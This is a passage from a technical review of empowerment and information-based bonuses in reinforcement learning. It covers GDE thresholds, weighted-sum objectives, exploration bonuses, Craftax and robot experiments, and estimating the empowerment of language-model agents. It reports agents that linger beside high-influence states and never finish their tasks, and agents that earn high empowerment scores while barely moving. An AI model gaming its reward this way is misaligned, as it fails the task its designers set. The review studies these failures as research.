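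The trouble with this interpretation is that the agent's calculation doesn't estimate how likely the goal is to change. The agent would stop at the same tunnel for just as long whether goals never changed or changed every minute. A cautious person waits until it seems safe to go ahead, but this agent's reasons for waiting are the same at every step, so it keeps waiting.

The agent also doesn't keep track of the steps it has already lost. At μ = 0.03, losing 200 points is equivalent to losing 6 nats, or 8.7 bits, of influence. An agent on this grid can have at most 5.36 bits of four-step influence, even in open space without noise. An agent that waits for 200 steps therefore loses more than it could be protecting, by its own weighting of points against influence.

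Waiting makes sense if the goal is likely to move soon. Suppose the goal is five steps ahead, through the tunnel, and might at any moment jump to a place ten steps behind the entrance. The agent can wait at the entrance until the goal moves, or walk straight ahead. Waiting scores better on average only if the chance of a jump is above roughly one in three at every step. If the chance is one in ten, walking scores more than ten points better. A designer who knows that goals change often enough to favor waiting could choose a low μ. Otherwise, an agent that stops at the tunnel is failing at its task.

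### When the goal moves

Catenacci Volpi and Polani's main argument for accepting a lower return is that it prepares the agent for goals it doesn't yet know about. They tested this on an 18-by-18 grid where the shortest route again passes through a tunnel. The optimal agent goes through the tunnel. With μ at 0.03 and a horizon of three steps, the GDE agent takes a longer route around it, through cells where it has more influence.

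After 5 to 8 steps, the goal jumps to a random cell. Neither agent knows in advance when it will move or where. Each agent then calculates a new policy of the same type as before and heads for the new goal. Over 10,000 runs, Catenacci Volpi and Polani report that the GDE agent did no worse than the optimal one and might have done slightly better.

The comparison includes only the return from the moment the goal moves, so it doesn't show any loss from the detour. Adding the earlier steps wouldn't show one either, because until the goal moves, both agents lose a point per step whichever way they walk, provided neither has arrived. The detour lowers the return only when the goal stays where it is and the GDE agent arrives late, and in this experiment the goal always moves.

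A fair test would count the return from the first step and include runs in which the goal never moves. Whether the detour helps would then depend on how often the goal moves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detour adds six steps when the goal stays put and saves half a step when it moves. The detour would save steps on average only if the goal moved in more than 92% of runs. A benefit that is slight at best can justify only a very small detour, unless the goal moves in almost every run.

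The two agents also differ both in where they are when the goal moves and in the kind of policy they follow afterwards. If both switched to the optimal policy after the change, the result would show whether the GDE agent had been in a better position. The published comparison might understate any such advantage, because the GDE agent may take another detour on the way to the new goal. It would also help to know how often each agent failed to reach the new goal, since an agent with a low μ would stop short of some goal locations.

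The experiment also doesn't compare GDE with a simpler method based on centrality. If a new goal can appear anywhere, an agent could prepare by staying close, on average, to all the other cells. Catenacci Volpi and Polani accept that measures of centrality could produce similar effects, but argue that empowerment has an advantage in noisy worlds because it counts only results that the agent can control. An agent that knew the odds of a change could do better than one using either method by planning for the change directly.

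Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested preparedness more generally by simulating 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every state offered eight actions and five possible results, and each result was a possible goal. They compared each state's empowerment with a score that rises with the chances of attaining the various goals from there. The rank correlation was 0.58, which means the two measures ordered a random pair of states the same way about four times in five.

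Empowerment is therefore a reasonable but unreliable guide to readiness for an unknown goal. The simulation also favoured empowerment, because every result was one that somebody might want. Agreement between the measures fell as the number of actions and results grew. In an environment full of irrelevant options, such as a dial with 64 settings, the measures might not agree at all.

### Noise, penalties and late decisions

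The last grid has 13 by 13 cells and two goals. Moves are more reliable here, succeeding 99% of the time. The path to one goal crosses penalty cells, where the agent loses 1.5 points on entry instead of 1. The path to the other crosses noisy cells, where the agent slips 20% of the time. The agent therefore has to choose between a small loss of reward and a temporary loss of control.

An agent that looks four steps ahead with μ at 10.2 crosses the noisy cells, as the optimal policy does. With μ at 6.7, it goes to the other goal and incurs a penalty on the way. Like ordinary empowerment, GDE is lower where there is noise. Catenacci Volpi and Polani see the result as evidence that the agent will accept a penalty to stay in control.

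However, the agent can't be giving up many points for influence. It can reach at most 41 cells in four moves, so it never has more than 3.71 nats of influence. At μ = 6.7, that much influence is worth only 0.55 points, or 0.8 if the formula measures influence in bits, as parts of the paper suggest. The two routes must therefore be close in value, and a larger penalty would probably send the agent back through the noise.

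Catenacci Volpi and Polani give mean action-values of −6.88 for μ = 6.7 and −4.84 for μ = 10.2, a difference of 2.04 points. Under the same limit, averages over all the cells of the same grid could differ by at most 0.8 points. The published figures may instead be averages over different sets of cells, such as those along each route.

This is also the only experiment in which the unscaled immediate reward could matter. Because μ multiplies later rewards but not the immediate one, a half-point penalty counts as 3.35 when it lies further ahead but only 0.5 when the agent is about to step into the cell. The penalty route therefore looks better at the last moment than the chosen trade-off implies. Rerunning the experiment with the immediate reward also scaled by μ would show whether the agent still chose that route.

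Both agents put off choosing between the goals. They first travel up the middle of the grid, along a line of cells with high GDE, and turn towards one goal only where they have to. In the middle, sequences of moves towards either goal are good enough to count, so the agent gets credit for being able to choose. Once it has moved well to one side, only one goal is still worth pursuing.

At μ = 10.2, the delay does not seem to hurt the agent's performance, since its behaviour matches the optimal policy. A grid often has many equally short routes, because the agent can make the same moves in a different order. GDE can break such ties in favour of the route that keeps both goals within reach. If one goal then disappeared, the agent would have lost little or nothing. This is a better case for GDE than the tunnel, where the agent keeps its options open by never finishing.

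### Settings chosen to fit the example

The values of μ range from 0.03 to 128 across these experiments, even though an ordinary step always loses the agent one point. The agent passes through a tunnel on one grid when μ is 0.17, and still detours around noise on another when μ is 6.7. Horizons vary from two steps to four. Catenacci Volpi and Polani chose each setting to illustrate a particular behaviour, which is a sensible way to explain a new measure. The results show that GDE can produce these behaviours, but not how often it would do so in environments that weren't designed to show them, or how a designer could find the right μ without watching the agent first.

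No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments. The closest follow-up is *Object Empowerment* (Rasheed, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Catenacci Volpi and Polani supervised. It doesn't use GDE, but it systematically varies the balance between empowerment and a task. The agent has to put a can into a bin and loses a point at every step. It can push the can there in 18 steps, or fetch a gripping tool first and finish in 15. Rasheed added the agent's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the reward at every step and let the agent learn by trial and error.

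Without the bonus, the agent needed about 37,200 attempts to learn the best solution. With a bonus that had a horizon of five steps and a weight of 0.09, it needed about 12,600. But if the weight was too high, the agent stayed beside the tool, moved it around and never completed the task, much like the GDE agent at the tunnel.

The best weight also depended on the horizon. A weight of 0.18 worked best for one-step empowerment, but failed completely at three steps or more. Rasheed concludes that a designer has to tune the two settings together. Multiplying each weight by the highest empowerment beside the tool suggests why:

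| Horizon | Highest empowerment (bits) | Best weight | Largest bonus per step | Weight that failed | Largest bonus per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

The agent failed when the bonus for standing beside the tool came to about 0.9 points per step, almost enough to cancel the point it lost for each step it didn't finish. Looking further ahead raises empowerment, so a smaller weight produces the same bonus. A designer could use this to set an upper limit on the weight before training, by keeping the bonus in the most empowered state well below the points lost per step of delay.

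## How else can reward and empowerment be combined?

Rasheed rewarded the agent for its empowerment at every step, in addition to the reward for its task. Most researchers who combine the two similarly add a weighted measure of influence to the reward, rather than setting a floor on performance. The measure varies because an agent can have influence in two ways. It can act now in a way that shows in the result, or it can move to a place from which it could do many things later.

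### Influence now and influence later

Leibfried and colleagues wrote an objective for each. The informative-action objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ α·rₜ + β·ln( p(aₜ|sₜ₊₁,sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

Here π is the agent's policy, and p is the probability that an observer who knows the policy and sees the next state would assign to the action the agent took. The weights α and β set how much reward and information count. The logarithm is the observer's score from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, so its average in a state is the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state. Belikov calls this average "on-policy empowerment", which is a form of effective empowerment.

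The empowered-state objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ α·rₜ + β·E(sₜ) ],

where E(sₜ) is the influence available in the current state. The agent first learns a policy that maximises information alone, by setting α to zero in the informative-action objective. E(sₜ) is the information that this policy achieves in the state. From then on it is a fixed number, and any standard learning method can treat it as part of the reward.

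Both objectives measure the agent's influence only one step ahead, but they sum it over time. This sum takes the place of measuring influence over a longer horizon, because a state also gains value if it leads to other states where the agent has influence.

Suppose an agent stands still in the middle of an open grid where it has five noiseless actions. Under the informative-action objective, it earns no bonus because an observer could predict its action. Under the empowered-state objective, it earns 2.32 bits (1.61 nats) at every step. To earn the same bonus under the informative-action objective, it would have to choose among the five actions at random.

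Either bonus can stop the agent from finishing a task, as Rasheed's did. Suppose the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal that ends the run. If β is above 0.62 points per nat, the agent does better by never reaching the goal. It then stands still under one objective and wanders under the other.

### A Bellman equation for both

The informative-action objective is the harder one to solve because its information bonus depends on the agent's policy. In an ordinary decision process, the reward for an action in a given state doesn't. In the earlier example with 100 actions, of which only one has a distinctive result, the bonus for that action is 6.64 bits if the agent takes it once in a hundred times, 1 bit if it takes it half the time, and zero if it always takes it. The best policy therefore depends on what the observer would guess, which itself changes with the policy.

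Leibfried and colleagues deal with this by treating the guess q as something else to optimise. The value of a state then satisfies

V(s) = max over π and q of the expected value of [ α·r + β·ln( q(a|s′,s) / π(a|s) ) + γ·V(s′) ].

With β = 0 this is the ordinary Bellman equation, and with α = 0 it describes an agent that accumulates influence alone. The best policy has the form

π(a|s) ∝ exp[ ( α·r + γ·E[V(s′)] ) / β + E[ln q(a|s′,s)] ].

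This closely resembles the GDE update, with 1/β in place of μ.

Leibfried and colleagues prove in three steps that the values exist and are unique. First, they fix both the policy and the guess, which fixes the bonus for each transition. Each update of the values then shrinks any error by a factor of γ, so only one set of values can be consistent. Second, they fix the values of the next states instead and show that an alternation like Blahut–Arimoto finds the best policy and guess for the current state. Third, they show that choosing the best pair at every update still leads to a single set of values, which is the highest that any policy can achieve.

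The same argument gives an algorithm with two loops. The inner loop finds the best policy and guess in each state, and the outer loop updates the values. For an agent with five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, α and β both equal to 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, the convergence theorem guarantees that 75 rounds of the outer loop bring every value to within 0.01 of the correct one, provided the inner loop converges each time. The values therefore cannot oscillate the way they did when Catenacci Volpi and Polani recalculated GDE from its own policy.

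The theorems show that the values are unique, but several policies may be equally good, for example when two actions have the same reward and the same results. The proofs assume that the rewards are bounded and that the agent can list its states and knows the transition probabilities, so they don't cover versions that use neural networks.

Leibfried and colleagues also show how soft actor-critic fits into this equation. If the observer ignores the result and assigns every action the same probability, the bonus becomes the entropy of the policy, apart from a constant. Soft actor-critic therefore rewards an agent for unpredictable actions even if they have no effect on the world. The entropy and empowerment bonuses are the same when every action has a different result, as in the four-action example.

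### Simulated robots

In 2019, Leibfried and colleagues turned both objectives into actor-critic methods for MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers commonly use to test robot learning. Actor-critic methods train one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate how good those actions are. Leibfried's team also had to train a network to infer actions from their results and another to predict the next state. They needed the predictions because the stored experience comes from older versions of the policy, while the bonus depends on what the current policy would do.

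Empowered actor-critic, which follows the informative-action objective, learned faster at first in the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to walk. Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment adds the empowered-state bonus to soft actor-critic, which improved its results with a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Both methods also did better early in training on three pendulum tasks. By the end of training, empowered actor-critic beat two older methods on almost every task, but it wasn't consistently better than soft actor-critic. The empowered-state bonus didn't always help soft actor-critic either.

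Leibfried and colleagues explain that a task may give high rewards in states where the agent has little influence, so that reward and empowerment partly conflict. In their grid world, for example, the goal is in the lower left corner, while the states with the most influence are in the upper right.

More recently, Ji and colleagues proved when the two signals can be expected to agree. In a finite world, a state's empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent there can adapt to an unknown reward, as long as all directions of reward are equally likely. If some are more likely than others, an empowered state may not help the agent adapt at all. In a continuous world, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still barely help with a given reward. Designers usually have a particular reward in mind, so these results give little reason to expect the bonus to guide the agent towards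 it.

### Bonuses for finding rare rewards

An empowerment bonus is more likely to be useful when the task gives the agent almost no guidance. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained agents in grid worlds where the only reward comes at the end, for instance after fetching a key and opening a door. One network predicted the agent's next observation from its current one, and another also used the agent's action. The bonus was the amount by which knowing the action improved the prediction, so it estimated the influence the agent actually exerted.

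They compared this agent with one that had no bonus and one that earned a bonus for unfamiliar observations. The table gives the average number of time steps before each agent reliably solved the task, over ten runs:

| Task | No bonus | Influence bonus | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6,700,000 | 670,000 | 330,000 |
| Key and locked door | 2,800,000 | 2,700,000 | 1,200,000 |
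| Corridor with a hidden key | 250,000 | 210,000 | 280,000 |

The influence bonus helped in the first and third tasks and made no significant difference in the second. Massari and colleagues counted each failed run as ten million steps, which probably accounts for much of the tenfold gap in the first task. The novelty bonus was clearly better than the influence bonus in that task, so the experiment is stronger evidence for adding some bonus than for adding an influence bonus in particular.

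Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, address the problem of agents that linger. They warn that an ordinary bonus can keep an agent from leaving a highly empowered state, and instead add

β × the highest empowerment the agent reaches at any point in the run.

Once an agent has visited its most empowered state, it keeps the credit wherever it goes next, so staying there for ten steps earns no more than passing through once. In practice, a network predicts this maximum for each state and action, and the prediction is part of the score the agent uses to choose actions, not part of the reward. Garg and colleagues also reduce β steadily to zero over the first half of training, so the agent spends the second half learning only its task.

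They tested the bonus on simulated tasks such as guiding a four-legged robot through a maze and moving a cube with a robot arm. With five runs per setting, the learner did better with the bonus than without it in five combinations of task and training data, and the bonus made little difference in the others. Combining it with a novelty bonus also improved some results. These results are better evidence for using empowerment as a temporary aid to learning than for having an agent keep weighing it against its task.

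### Paying for varied outcomes

Sometimes the designer wants the variety itself. A table tennis robot that always returns the ball to the same spot is easy to beat, however accurate it is. In 2017, Gabriel, Akrour and colleagues, in *Empowered Skills*, proposed maximising

average reward + β·H(O),

where O is an outcome that the designer picks out, such as the place where the ball lands, and H(O) is its entropy. The policy is a probability distribution over the settings of a whole movement. The robot draws one group of settings from it, carries out the movement and observes a single outcome.

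Gabriel and colleagues first tried this on a simulated arm with five joints that had to reach a target. The outcome was the final position of the middle joint. They compared their method with REPS, the algorithm on which they had built it, and with MORE, which keeps the search for good movements from narrowing too quickly. Each figure is an average of five trials, and the reward is followed by its standard deviation:

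| Method | Outcome entropy (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| REPS | −17.4 | −3,900 ± 3,270 |
| MORE | −14.3 | −2,144 ± 1,946 |
| Empowered Skills, β = 100 | −11.0 | −4,032 ± 3,329 |
| Empowered Skills, β = 1,000 | −8.7 | −4,316 ± 3,363 |
| Empowered Skills, β = 10,000 | −5.7 | −4,406 ± 2,480 |

The entropy of a continuous quantity is negative when its values are packed into a very small region. An increase of one nat means the values spread over a region about 2.7 times as large. At the highest β, the arm therefore used a far wider range of postures than it did with REPS. Its average reward was 13% worse, but rewards varied so much between trials that this difference may be due to chance. MORE had the best average reward. Its movement settings were also by far the most random, yet its postures varied less than those of Empowered Skills, so randomness in an agent's choices doesn't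 necessarily produce variety in the results.

The arm could afford the variety because it can hold its hand in nearly the same place while its middle joint is in many different positions. Table tennis is less forgiving. There the outcome was the landing place of the ball, and the reward depended on how close the ball landed to a target:

| Method | Outcome entropy (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
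| REPS | −8.1 | 18.1 |
| Empowered Skills, β = 10 | −3.7 | 17.7 |
| Empowered Skills, β = 100 | −2.9 | 17.4 |
| Empowered Skills, β = 1,000 | −1.7 | 10.5 |

Compared with REPS, the robot gained 5.2 nats at β = 100 and lost only 0.7 points. Raising β to 1,000 gained another 1.2 nats but lost 6.9 points, because some of the shots hit the net. The robot also moved the centre of its shots away from the target and towards the middle of the table. If it had kept aiming at the target, which was near the edge, about half of such widely spread shots would have missed the table.

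These figures also suggest that β did not reliably set how many points a nat was worth. At β = 10, each nat should be worth 10 points. By that measure, the policy that Gabriel and colleagues trained with β = 1,000 scores −6.0, while the one they trained with β = 10 scores −19.4. The search at β = 10 therefore seems to have settled on a policy well short of the best one for its own objective, probably because a low β doesn't stop the policy from narrowing too early in training.

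### When variety is influence

Outcome entropy is only the variety term of mutual information. If outcomes can be counted and the settings of a movement fully determine its outcome, a policy's outcome entropy equals the mutual information between settings and outcome, and the highest entropy any policy could achieve equals empowerment. For continuous outcomes without noise, the mutual information is infinite, but entropy can be used instead because it is finite and still ranks policies by how widely their outcomes spread.

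In the earlier example where the world swaps left and right one time in ten, both actions are equally noisy, so entropy overstates the agent's influence by the same amount for every policy. Even with this noise, an agent that maximises entropy still chooses the policy with the most influence.

When some actions are noisier than others, maximising the two measures leads to different behaviour. The earlier agent that can wait or push maximises its influence by pushing 40% of the time. To maximise outcome entropy, it should always push, because the result is then a coin toss with 1 bit of entropy, but an agent that always does the same thing has no influence. On a real table, a robot that maximised outcome entropy might learn to hit the ball with the edge of its racket, because the ball's direction would be unpredictable.

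### Choosing among a policy's own suggestions

All these bonuses affect the agent's behavior only through training, so if a designer changes the weight, the agent first has to learn new estimates of future value. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) avoids this delay by leaving the reward unchanged. Soft actor-critic trains a policy on the task as usual. At each step, the program draws 256 possible actions from that policy, scores each one for influence, and uses the scores to choose one. The idea comes from language models, where a program may generate several answers and keep the one that scores best.

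The score compares two learned predictions of the next state. Let ρ be the probability of an action's expected result given that action, divided by the probability of the same result when the action is unknown. The score is

ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1,

which is high when the action leads somewhere the agent wouldn't usually end up. The last two terms keep the score from being negative. A single setting then controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. At one extreme the program picks one of the 256 actions at random, so the agent follows the task policy, and at the other it always takes the action with the highest score.

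Always taking the most informative action does not maximise information, because it can make the agent's behaviour fairly predictable again. In the example with 100 actions, if the policy chose evenly, the 256 candidates would include the distinctive action 92% of the time, and the agent would take it each time. Kobayashi retrains the predictions on new experience after each episode, which should lower an action's score once it becomes common.

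Kobayashi tested nine settings with 50 runs each on two simple tasks. Favouring influence made the results gradually worse when the agent only had to keep a pole upright from an upright start, but improved them when it had to find a distant target, so no fixed setting suited both tasks.

For three harder tasks, Kobayashi therefore drew a new setting at random for each episode and ran each method eight times. The random settings gave the best results for a running cheetah and the second-best for a running two-legged walker, where always taking the highest score worked best. For a four-legged robot, the random settings sped up early progress, but following the task policy alone gave the best final results.

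The method operates when the agent chooses an action, but these results measure how much it helps training. In the final tests, Kobayashi switched the selection off and let the trained policy act on its own. The experiments therefore don't show how much reward an agent would lose if it kept selecting for influence while doing its task.

The selection does limit how far the agent can stray from the task policy. In the simpler version that Kobayashi extends, the chosen actions maximise the expected score while their distribution stays within a set distance of that policy. This resembles GDE, except that GDE sets a minimum action-value instead of a maximum distance from a policy. The difference matters on a cliff path, where an action only slightly different from the policy's usual choice can be disastrous, and only a limit on action-value would rule it out.

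### Influence as a way to learn causes

*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment one stage earlier, to help an agent learn how its world works. The agent trains a "dense" model, which predicts each part of the next state from every part of the current one. It then learns a causal mask that removes the connections it treats as irrelevant. For example, a robot arm that pushes a block can ignore a marker elsewhere on the table.

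An exploration policy then gathers experience by maximising

empowerment under the masked model − empowerment under the dense model.

The agent uses this experience to correct the mask, and finally learns its task with the reward

task reward + λ × curiosity.

The curiosity term rewards the agent for visiting situations that the dense model predicts better than the masked one. Empowerment therefore affects the data the agent learns from but is never part of the task reward.

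In a simulated world where changing the colour of one object affects the colours of others, both this method and an earlier one called CDL identified the simple causal structures almost perfectly. In the most complex structure, the new method found 97% of the true connections and CDL found 92%. For both methods, about 96–97% of the reported connections were correct. With a different technique for discovering causes, the share of true connections found rose from 79% to 90%. Cao and colleagues ran each experiment four times.

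They also report higher task rewards than earlier methods, but in these tests that advantage seems to come from curiosity, while empowerment seems to contribute mainly to the causal model. With λ = 0, the agent earned about as much as one that used CDL. It did best at λ = 1, and larger values made it explore too widely.

Even that contribution may not come from influence itself. The difference between the two empowerments has three terms, and Cao and colleagues drop two of them to simplify training. The remaining term measures how much the two models' predictions disagree. An agent that maximises it looks for situations that would test the mask, whether or not its actions have much effect there.

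### Floor or weighted sum

For a single decision, a floor and a weighted sum can give the same answer, because GDE's multiplier μ is a weight on action-value. If the weight is placed on information instead, the equivalent weight is β = 1/μ. In the example with four actions, a weight of 0.91 points per nat gives the same answer as a threshold of −1.5.

The two methods give different answers once the agent adds up bonuses over time. GDE calculates action-values from the task alone, while the equation of Leibfried and colleagues also includes future influence. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that lead to different results, with rewards of −1 and −2. The worse action leads to a further choice among four distinct and equally good results, which is worth 1.39 nats. With μ = 1.10, GDE's one-step probing distribution gives the worse action a probability of 0.25. The weighted sum with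 the matching β adds 1.26 points to that action's value, and the agent takes it with a probability of 0.57. The mean reward is −1.25 with GDE and −1.57 with the weighted sum, and no part of the weighted sum's objective prevents this drop.

Over many steps, the difference can determine whether the agent reaches its goal at all. A weight of 0.91 points per nat gives a moderate trade-off in the example with four actions, but on the open grid, an agent already does better by never reaching its goal at 0.62 points per nat.

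A floor on reward can also apply to the whole run, as it does for Wu and colleagues' agent that sends messages through its actions. Their graph of influence against required reward never bends upwards, so every point on it is also the best result for some weighted sum. The two methods are therefore equivalent again, at least in worlds small enough to solve exactly. A separate floor for each state generally amounts to a different weight in each state, which no single β can reproduce.

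A floor lets the designer decide in advance how many points the agent may give up, but GDE needs a horizon, a threshold for every state, and action-values from an already solved task. The weighted sum needs only a ratio between α and β, and the agent can learn its task and its influence together. But the designer finds out only after training how many points the agent gives up at that ratio, and the number changes with the scale of the rewards, the discount factor and the number of options.

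If influence is rewarded only to speed up learning, this uncertainty matters less, because the designer can reduce the weight to zero, as Garg and colleagues do. If the agent is supposed to keep its influence while it works, setting a minimum on the return of the whole run is safer, because it limits what the agent actually loses, which GDE's thresholds do not.

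## Can empowerment be estimated in large environments?

A floor on return or a weight on influence is only useful if a program can calculate the agent's influence. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does this exactly, but it has to go through every action sequence and every state that might result. In the survival game Craftax-Classic, the agent has 17 actions, which makes about two trillion sequences of ten actions. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) points out that a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take more than 10¹²⁰ forms, and that the exact method treats each one as a separate state.

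The algorithm also needs the probability of every result, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know. An agent that seeks higher empowerment has to repeat the calculation for each state it might move to. Leibfried and colleagues kept the computation manageable in their MuJoCo experiments by measuring influence only one step ahead. Measuring it further ahead in a large environment requires an approximation.

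### Networks that guess the actions

The observer in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm guesses the agent's actions from their result. No way of guessing can score higher than the mutual information, so the score of a neural network trained to guess is a lower bound on it. Mohamed and Rezende train one network to guess the actions from the first and last states, another to propose action sequences, and a third to output the state's empowerment directly. Training requires only a record of where the agent started, what it did and where it ended up. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

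In rooms with at most 400 states, where the exact algorithm still works, the method's empowerment estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values, even though its networks received only images. In larger worlds, the agent walled itself off from flowing lava and ran away from a predator. All of these experiments used a horizon of five steps.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, object that methods of this kind need a lot of data, train unstably and may be biased. Their alternative, Latent-GCE, learns new coordinates for states and actions so that it can apply the capacity formula Tiomkin and colleagues used for pendulums. Zhao and colleagues train a network on recorded runs to produce the sensitivity matrix, so they don't need the equations of motion. Their agent learned to balance a pendulum upright from images alone.

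In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues tried both methods on harder problems. Neither method got a simulated four-legged robot, known as an ant, to move much in an arena. Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable because errors in the guessing network distorted the choice of action sequences, which spoiled the data for further training. Latent-GCE has to try enough action sequences in the states where influence is high, and this becomes harder as the number of joints grows. Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues reconstructed parts of both. Some of the failures may come from the reconstruction, although their version of Latent-GCE did find the right states for a pendulum and for a ball in a box.

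### Counting skills instead of action sequences

Ji and colleagues replace action sequences with skills, or labelled reactive policies. The program draws a label at random, the agent carries out that skill, and a classifier guesses the label from the starting state and a later state. If the agent has eight equally likely skills and the classifier always identifies the right one, the agent has at least 3 bits of influence. In general,

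classifier's average score ≤ effective empowerment of the skills ≤ potential empowerment of the state.

The first inequality allows for bad guesses by the classifier, and the second follows from the definitions. The number of skills that produce distinguishable results from a state therefore sets a lower limit on that state's empowerment.

*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) had already used sets of skills to estimate empowerment without a simulator. Ji and colleagues add a second policy, which looks for states where many skills work. It controls the agent for the first 100 steps of each run. The program then draws a skill, and the skill policy carries it out for 300 steps in the robot experiments or up to 900 in Craftax-Classic.

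The skill policy is rewarded for reaching states from which the classifier can identify the skill's label. The seeking policy is rewarded with the estimated influence of each state it visits, which is the average expected score of eight random skills starting there. The agent practises its skills from the states that the seeking policy reaches, and the seeking policy learns which of those states have high estimated influence.

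### Craftax-Classic

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights, and sees only part of the world at a time. Ji and colleagues gave their agent no reward for the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting stone or defeating an enemy. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of them per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent that explored without external rewards.

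The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It also avoided or killed zombies and skeletons, as one would expect if death ends all influence. An agent that earned a point for every step it stayed alive learned to survive but not to craft. Early in training, the empowered agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues call this building a house. Shelter may not be the only reason, because placing an object also changes the agent's inventory, and the experiment measured only the agent's influence over its inventory.

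The measure covers only the inventory because, if it included health, an agent would get credit for being able to injure itself. The restriction probably also helped with the achievements, many of which involve gathering or making things.

The comparison with earlier agents has another weakness, because the official step count leaves out some of the simulation. To train the classifier, the program copies the game when the seeking policy stops and runs fresh skills from the copy. This adds 0.9 uncounted steps for each counted one. A physical robot couldn't do this because the state of a real room can't be copied, but the robot experiments used a variant that doesn't need copies.

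The number of achievements is also an imperfect measure of empowerment. The classifier's score includes a correction that makes it a valid lower bound on empowerment but discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues leave the correction out for the first 30% of training and then phase it in. The agent unlocked the most achievements, more than nine, when they left the correction out throughout, but its scores then no longer estimated a valid lower bound. It unlocked far fewer when they included the correction from the start.

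### The ant and the ball

The same method produces different behaviour depending on the outcome variable. Ji and colleagues put the ant in a closed arena with a ball, and a robotic gripper in an area with three blocks:

| Influence measured over | Where the seeking policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 variables of the ant and ball | The centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
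| The ball's position | The ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| The positions of the three blocks | Behind the blocks | Knock them in different directions |

The ant can influence the outcome just by moving its own body if the outcome includes all 42 variables, and it can reach the most places from the centre. If the outcome includes only the ball, walking has no value unless it brings the ant within reach of the ball.

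The two ant experiments also differ in layout. In the first, the ant starts in a corner and the ball lies 1.5 metres beyond the centre. In the second, the ball starts at the centre and the ant starts most of the way there, so an ant that just walked to the centre would also end up near the ball. The skills are better evidence of the outcome variable's effect, because kicking the ball in many directions is useful only if the ball's position is part of the outcome.

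In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues explain why such agents go to central places. They consider all the distributions of future states that an agent can produce from its current state. They measure distance between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and find the distribution that minimizes the distance to the farthest of them. That minimum distance equals the state's potential empowerment. A place is therefore central relative to the agent's possible futures, and may not be at the center of the map. In a small grid world with a key that opened extra areas, the agent fetched the key before going to the middle.

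### High scores for trivial behaviour

Ji and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by removing them. When they trained the seeking policy and the skills in separate runs, the policy no longer reached the centre of the arena and didn't reach the blocks reliably. The skills had learned to work only from the original starting point, so the program couldn't estimate their value well elsewhere.

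A more flexible classifier made the behaviour worse. In the ball experiment, skills trained with the original classifier moved the ball through 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, while those trained with the flexible classifier covered only 280. In the first ant experiment, the flexible classifier gave a higher empowerment estimate than the original, even though the ant covered less ground. A flexible classifier can identify skills from tiny differences in posture, so the agent can get a high score while barely moving.

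Ji and colleagues reduce this problem in the robot experiments by adding random noise to the states the classifier receives, so that it can't rely on differences smaller than the noise. The designer therefore decides how large a difference must be to count, as Jung and colleagues did when they adjusted the noise in their pendulum experiments.

Garg and colleagues describe the same problem for a fixed number of skills K. Without noise, the estimate reaches γ log K, where γ is the discount factor, whenever no two skills pass through the same state after the start. With 16 skills and γ = 0.99, any starting state that meets this condition scores 3.96 bits, whether the skills lead to opposite ends of a building or stay within a millimetre of each other. The number of skills also caps the estimate. An agent that could reliably reach a thousand places has almost 10 bits of influence, but with 16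 skills the estimate can never exceed 4 bits.

In a continuous world, high empowerment may barely help with a given reward, because the outcomes an agent can choose between may differ only slightly. Suppose a robot can put its hand in 1,024 distinguishable positions, all within a millimetre of each other, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment. If its reward changes by at most one point per metre, choosing the best position instead of the worst gains at most 0.001 points.

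Even with a few separate outcomes, more empowerment doesn't always prepare an agent better for an unknown task. Suppose one state lets the agent reach either of two places without fail, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Another lets it aim for any of three places and succeed 88% of the time, with failures split evenly between the other two, which gives it 0.94 bits. Suppose also that the rewards in these places are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and that the agent learns them before choosing where to go. Its expected reward is then 0.56 in the first state and 0.69 in the second, but an agent that maximised empowerment would choose the first.

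### Agents that work in text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure the influence of language models that browse websites or operate software. Their measure is the average, over the states an agent visits, of

I(next action ; later state | current state).

This is effective empowerment because it depends on the actions the model actually takes. A model that always takes the same action in a given situation has zero effective empowerment there, even if it has many useful alternatives.

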